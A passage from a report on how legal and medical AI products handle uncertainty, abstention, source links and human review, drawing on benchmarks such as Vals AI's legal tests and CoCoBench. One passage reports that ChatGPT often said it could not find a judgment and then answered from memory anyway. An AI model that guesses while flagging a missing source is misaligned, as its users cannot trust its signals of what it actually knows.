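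The third pattern is tiered tool use, for which the guide suggests starting with a simple method such as UALA, described earlier. The guide tells developers not to trust a tool's output blindly, and suggests asking the user when the output is unexpected. The survey notes that most published methods decide whether to call a tool but don't handle errors in its output. In legal research, handling those errors matters more than deciding whether to call the tool, since Westlaw's tool misread judgments that it had correctly retrieved.

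For long tasks, the guide recommends carrying uncertainty forward from step to step. The simplest version adds each step's uncertainty score to a running total and compares the total with a limit before any expensive or irreversible action. However, the total grows with the length of the task, so a fixed limit would stop long routine tasks as readily as short doubtful ones. For example, twenty steps with an uncertainty of 0.05 each add up to 1.0, the same as two steps at 0.5 each.

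The survey's introduction names medicine and law among the fields where unreliable output is most serious, but the guide's examples of high-stakes tasks are mathematics competitions and scientific questions. None of its scenarios has a clinician or lawyer as the user, and this affects its advice on abstention. Zhang and colleagues rate abstention as low in both cost and complexity because it takes one calculation and a simple if/else check. That rating covers only the computation, not the work abstention leaves for people. The diagnostic agent tested on Boston emergency cases declined to decide for 279 of 551 patients, whom doctors then had to assess.

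Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the survey includes no large comparative experiments. They also argue that an uncertainty-aware system should ultimately be judged by how well it works with people. The guide is useful for choosing a component, but a hospital would have to work out for itself how many reviewers it needs.

### Minimum standards for healthcare

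*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies from a search covering January 2019 to April 2026. Only a minority reported calibration, and few measured abstention. Sixty-nine of the studies used benchmarks, past records or simulated workflows, and nine took place in real care. Only nine of the 78 described any monitoring after deployment.

Ferreira and Rosa propose minimum standards for systems that influence diagnosis or treatment:

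- calibrated confidence, or another explicit measure of uncertainty
- a defined way to abstain on unfamiliar or highly ambiguous inputs
- human review and sign-off for every output that directly influences such a decision
- a documented route for reporting and investigating incidents

The review's standards come from regulatory guidance and principles of risk management and, according to the review, still need testing in real clinical settings. The review shows that researchers seldom report calibration, but without that testing it can't show that patients would be safer if they did. One of its tables places Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act in a middle, "limited-risk" tier, although those articles set duties for high-risk systems.

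Under the sign-off rule, a doctor would have to approve every output, including the 272 diagnoses that the Boston agent kept. The doctor could still use confidence scores to decide where to look first, but the scores would no longer reduce the number of cases to review.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, take the opposite approach and measure how much review a system needs. Their team at Scale AI tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The researchers look for the policy that requires the least review while meeting a reliability target, then test it unchanged on new cases.

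GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. In a hospital with 1,000 audits, choosing GPT-5.4 would mean 96 more reviews for the same certified reliability, a difference that comparing accuracy alone wouldn't show.

The 76% target is low for clinical work, since nearly a quarter of the results could still be wrong. The figures also don't show that stated confidence is good at finding errors. Reviewing a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases would raise its accuracy to about 81% if reviewers corrected every mistake they saw. Real reviewers make mistakes, and some of the gap may be the margin that the statistical test requires. Even so, a buyer should ask for a comparison with random review before paying for a confidence score.

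### From "hallucination-free" to linked sources

Legal vendors used to make stronger claims than they do now. Magesh and colleagues recorded that in 2023 Casetext, which first built CoCounsel, spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations through retrieval, and Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext that year, spoke of avoiding them.

By 2026 Thomson Reuters was marketing CoCounsel as easy for lawyers to check. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, the company rebuilt the product and promised that every citation would link to a source the lawyer can open and read. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* also promises that users can trace every output to verifiable sources. When the evaluation company Vals AI tested CoCounsel, it found explanations in the main text and exact quotations from the sources in footnotes.

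All of this helps a lawyer check an answer, but a buyer needs test results to know how likely the answers are to be right.

### Who took part in the Vals AI tests

Vals AI ran two rounds of tests on legal products in 2025. Its *Industry Reports* gives the February results for seven tasks, such as extracting clauses and summarising documents. Its *VLAIR* (2025) gives the October results for legal research. Vendors chose whether to enter and could withdraw before publication.

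| Vendor | February 2025, document tasks | October 2025, legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel) | Took part in four tasks | Did not opt in |
| LexisNexis (Lexis+ AI) | Withdrew from the three tasks it had entered | Did not opt in |
| Harvey | Took part in six tasks and withdrew from one | Not among the published participants |
| vLex (Vincent AI) | Took part in five tasks and withdrew from one | Withdrew before publication |
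| Vecflow (Oliver) | Took part in five tasks | Not among the published participants |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | Not among the published participants | Took part |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Not among the published participants | Took part |

LexisNexis withdrew in February, after Vals AI had written its report. The October report says the vendors that had earlier signed up for legal research "chose not to be included", but doesn't name them. The details in the table come from the trade press. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis said neither company had opted in, without giving a reason, while vLex agreed to take part and then pulled out.

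The right to withdraw makes the headline result hard to interpret. All four published products scored between 74% and 78%, against 69% for the lawyers. But if eight products had entered and the three that lost to the lawyers had withdrawn, the report would still show every product beating the lawyers. There is no evidence that this happened, and a vendor might withdraw because it disagreed with the method. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* explains that vendors in the first round could leave after seeing their results, but that Vals AI would make the withdrawal public. Readers can then at least tell which results are missing.

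Vaquill AI, which sells a competing research tool, argues in its marketing that the refusals by Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are a warning about their products. The refusals are a reason to ask both companies for figures, but they don't show what the figures would be. Vaquill AI says its own tool hasn't been tested by Vals AI either.

The October test also gives some evidence of how products behave when they lack a source. Out of 200 questions, Alexi reported that it couldn't find the right documents for two, and Midpage and ChatGPT each did so for eight. ChatGPT often said that it couldn't find a judgment and then answered from memory, which earned it some partial credit. Vals AI gave accuracy half the weight and had no separate score for declining to answer, so the test rewarded guessing in much the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

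A lawyer who relied on ChatGPT to flag when it had no source would have missed most of its errors. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, losing about 20 points. The eight questions where it flagged a problem could account for at most four of those points, even if it scored zero on all eight.

A firm might do better with a simple rule that sends every question involving the law of more than one jurisdiction to a person, without computing a confidence score. The products scored 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions of this kind, although ChatGPT's score didn't fall. Fourteen questions are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the products have changed since Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025.

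In a newer Vals AI test, 23 models met 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services and did better at explaining the law, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The test covered general models rather than legal vendors' products, but the result still matters to anyone who adds abstention to a public service.

### What Thomson Reuters discloses about CoCounsel

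Thomson Reuters (2024) described its own benchmark for CoCounsel, in which a language model graded the product's answers against ideal answers written by attorneys. One example asked whether a company could transfer a contract in a merger. CoCounsel's short answer said "with notice" instead of "with 30 days' prior written notice", which the grader identified as a minor difference and accepted.

The current benchmark, CoCoBench, is more ambitious, with hundreds of tasks written by attorneys. Thomson Reuters (2026) says that over 15,000 hours of work went into it, including engineering. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports on 50 of the harder tasks, each estimated to take a lawyer six hours. In one, the software receives an antitrust complaint and has to write the client a memo on possible defences. CoCounsel finished each task in under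 eight minutes, and attorneys judged its response stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

That leaves just over 60% on which they didn't, and the post doesn't report how many of those responses were as good as the reference and how many were worse. The uncertainty is also large with only 50 tasks. If CoCounsel won 19, the true share could be from about 25% to 53%. Alexander, a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, doesn't say whether the attorneys knew which response came from the software.

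CoCoBench sorts claims by whether they have proper support, lack a citation, rest on faulty reasoning, cite an invented authority or cite the wrong source. It also distinguishes passages that partly support a claim from those that don't support it at all. Alexander argues that misattribution, the error in the invented citation case, can be more dangerous than fabrication because the authority exists and everything looks credible.

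But the post gives no rates for these errors and refers readers to a longer technical article for the method. A lawyer would learn far more from the misattribution rate than from the comparison with reference answers. If 2% of citations were misattributed and errors were independent, a memo with 30 citations would have a 45% chance of containing at least one misattribution. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 6%. Attorneys could prefer the software's memo to the expert's at either rate, so the comparison doesn't measure this risk.

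### Eight products compared

The table compares five products used for legal work with three used in medicine. It leaves out the reference and note-writing tools that many hospitals use, so it isn't a representative sample. "Not described" means only that the table's sources, which are vendor statements, tests and press reports, don't mention the feature. The product may still have it.

| Product | Confidence score | Abstention | Source links | Escalation to a person | Performance figures |
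|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | Not described | Not described | Yes, with quotations | The lawyer checks everything | 73% to 90% on four document tasks (Vals AI) |
| Lexis+ AI | Not described | Some refusals in the 2024 test | Yes | The lawyer checks everything | About 17% of answers hallucinated in 2024 (Magesh and colleagues) |
| Harvey | Not described | Not described | Not described | The lawyer checks everything | 65% to 95% on six document tasks (Vals AI) |
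| Midpage | Not described | Reported missing sources on 8 of 200 questions | Cites sources | The lawyer checks everything | About 80% accuracy in legal research (Vals AI) |
| ChatGPT | Not described | Reported missing sources on 8 of 200 questions, but often answered anyway | Cites web sources | The user decides | 80% accuracy in legal research (Vals AI) |
| AI Consult | Colours that show severity | Not described | Not described | The clinical officer decides | Diagnostic errors in about 20% of visits with a green tick |
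| Doctronic | Not described | Passes the request on | Not described | Fixed rules, such as conflicting information | Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
| Nolla | Used for referral | Passes the patient on | Not described | Referral when confidence is too low | Over 96% agreement with doctors in the company's own tests |

The figures for CoCounsel and Harvey date from February 2025, and those for Lexis+ AI from 2024. Vaquill AI says that LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI with Protégé in early 2026, so the 17% figure may be a poor guide to what its customers use today. The market has grown quickly. Harvey now has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026).

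The legal products leave the lawyer to check every answer. Doctronic and Nolla can prescribe without a doctor's approval once their early review stages end, so they have to decide which patients need a doctor. Only Nolla describes using the AI's confidence to make that decision. How a product handles uncertainty seems to depend mainly on whether a person will see every output.

The two measures that matter for selective autonomy are coverage and the error rate on accepted cases, and Utah's figures for Doctronic come closest to providing both. These figures are public because the state released them. A law firm that wants the same figures for a research tool will probably have to require them in the contract.

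### Why so few products describe a score

Some providers don't release token probabilities, which can explain why a vendor uses a weaker uncertainty score, but not why it would use none. Of the 78 healthcare studies in the scoping review, 49 used proprietary models through a provider's interface. Even without token probabilities, the conformal methods that Zhang and colleagues describe need only sampled text, and Chatrath and colleagues built their review policies on confidence that the agents stated in words.

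Price is another reason to avoid repeated runs, but a weak one for long legal tasks. Suppose a CoCounsel memo costs $5 in computing and would otherwise take a lawyer six hours at $300 an hour. Four extra runs would cost $20, the same as four minutes of the lawyer's time. Comparing the results is the harder problem, because five memos can reach the same conclusion through different cases, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as agreement. A service that charges $4 to renew a prescription has much less money to spend on extra runs, though its yes-or-no decisions are easier to compare.

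The shortage of checked outcomes is a better explanation. Max Junestrand, chief executive of the legal AI company Legora, said at a Stanford conference that a coding error shows up immediately, while a legal error may not surface until somebody sues the client (Broadband Breakfast, *Legal Tech Valuations Surge In 2026 Because of AI*, 2026). A vendor can't calibrate a score for "this defence will succeed" if it learns the result years later or never. Medicine has a similar problem when patients go elsewhere.

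This explanation works less well for citations. A lawyer can check the same day whether a judgment supports a proposition, without waiting for a court. At 12 minutes each, labelling 1,000 citations takes 200 hours, far less than the 15,000 hours that went into CoCoBench. A large vendor could therefore spare the time to estimate its misattribution rate and test a score against it. Thomson Reuters may well have done so internally.

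Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is mostly inference. A stored score of 97% beside a false citation would embarrass the vendor. A score of 55% would embarrass the lawyer who filed the citation, but it would also prove that the vendor had given a warning. At the same conference, Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra said that the rules on legal advice place responsibility on a human, and that no model is right every time. He was defending the regulation of AI-delivered legal advice, so his remark doesn't show that Harvey fears lawsuits, but it does suggest a simpler incentive. If the lawyer has to check everything and answers for any mistake, the vendor gains little by publishing a number that makes its product look less reliable than a rival's.

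The last explanation is that vendors have little evidence that displaying a score would help. Devic and colleagues found hardly any realistic tests of uncertainty displays on people, and the trials of Penda's AI Consult didn't test a confidence score. Vendors therefore have good reason to hesitate before printing "62%" beside a diagnosis, but they could still use the score inside the software to trigger a second search or decide which citation the lawyer sees first. Users might never know that a product did this, which is another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the blanks in the table.

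### The case for links and mandatory review

Vendors may be right to provide links to sources rather than confidence scores. A lawyer can settle whether a citation is correct by opening the linked judgment. A score of 90% only indicates how often the software tends to be right, so the lawyer still has to find out whether this citation is one of the errors. Links don't need calibration data, and a model update doesn't invalidate them as it can invalidate a score threshold. They also suit US lawyers' existing duty to check every citation.

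The dermatology experiment and *Farris* both showed that the reader is the weak point. Mandatory review relies on people staying careful through the whole list, and using a score to put the doubtful items first could help.

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, three of them bad. A lawyer catches 90% of the errors in the first ten, then tires and catches 60% of the errors in the other 20. With the citations in random order, the lawyer catches 2.1 of the three bad ones on average. If sorting the citations by confidence score, lowest first, puts two of the bad ones in the first ten, the average rises to 2.4. But if the lawyer relaxes because the rest have high scores, and catches only 30% of the errors among them, the average falls back to 2.1. The score helps only if it doesn't make people careless about high-scoring citations, which a vendor could measure by planting errors in test briefs.

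Links and full review are therefore the better default for court filings, and reviewers can also use a score to decide what to check first. This argument doesn't apply to software that closes cases alone, such as Nolla's app when it prescribes a cream without a doctor, or an agent that keeps a diagnosis no doctor will review. No professional opens the source in these cases, and the software needs a way to select which patients a doctor should see, which links don't provide.
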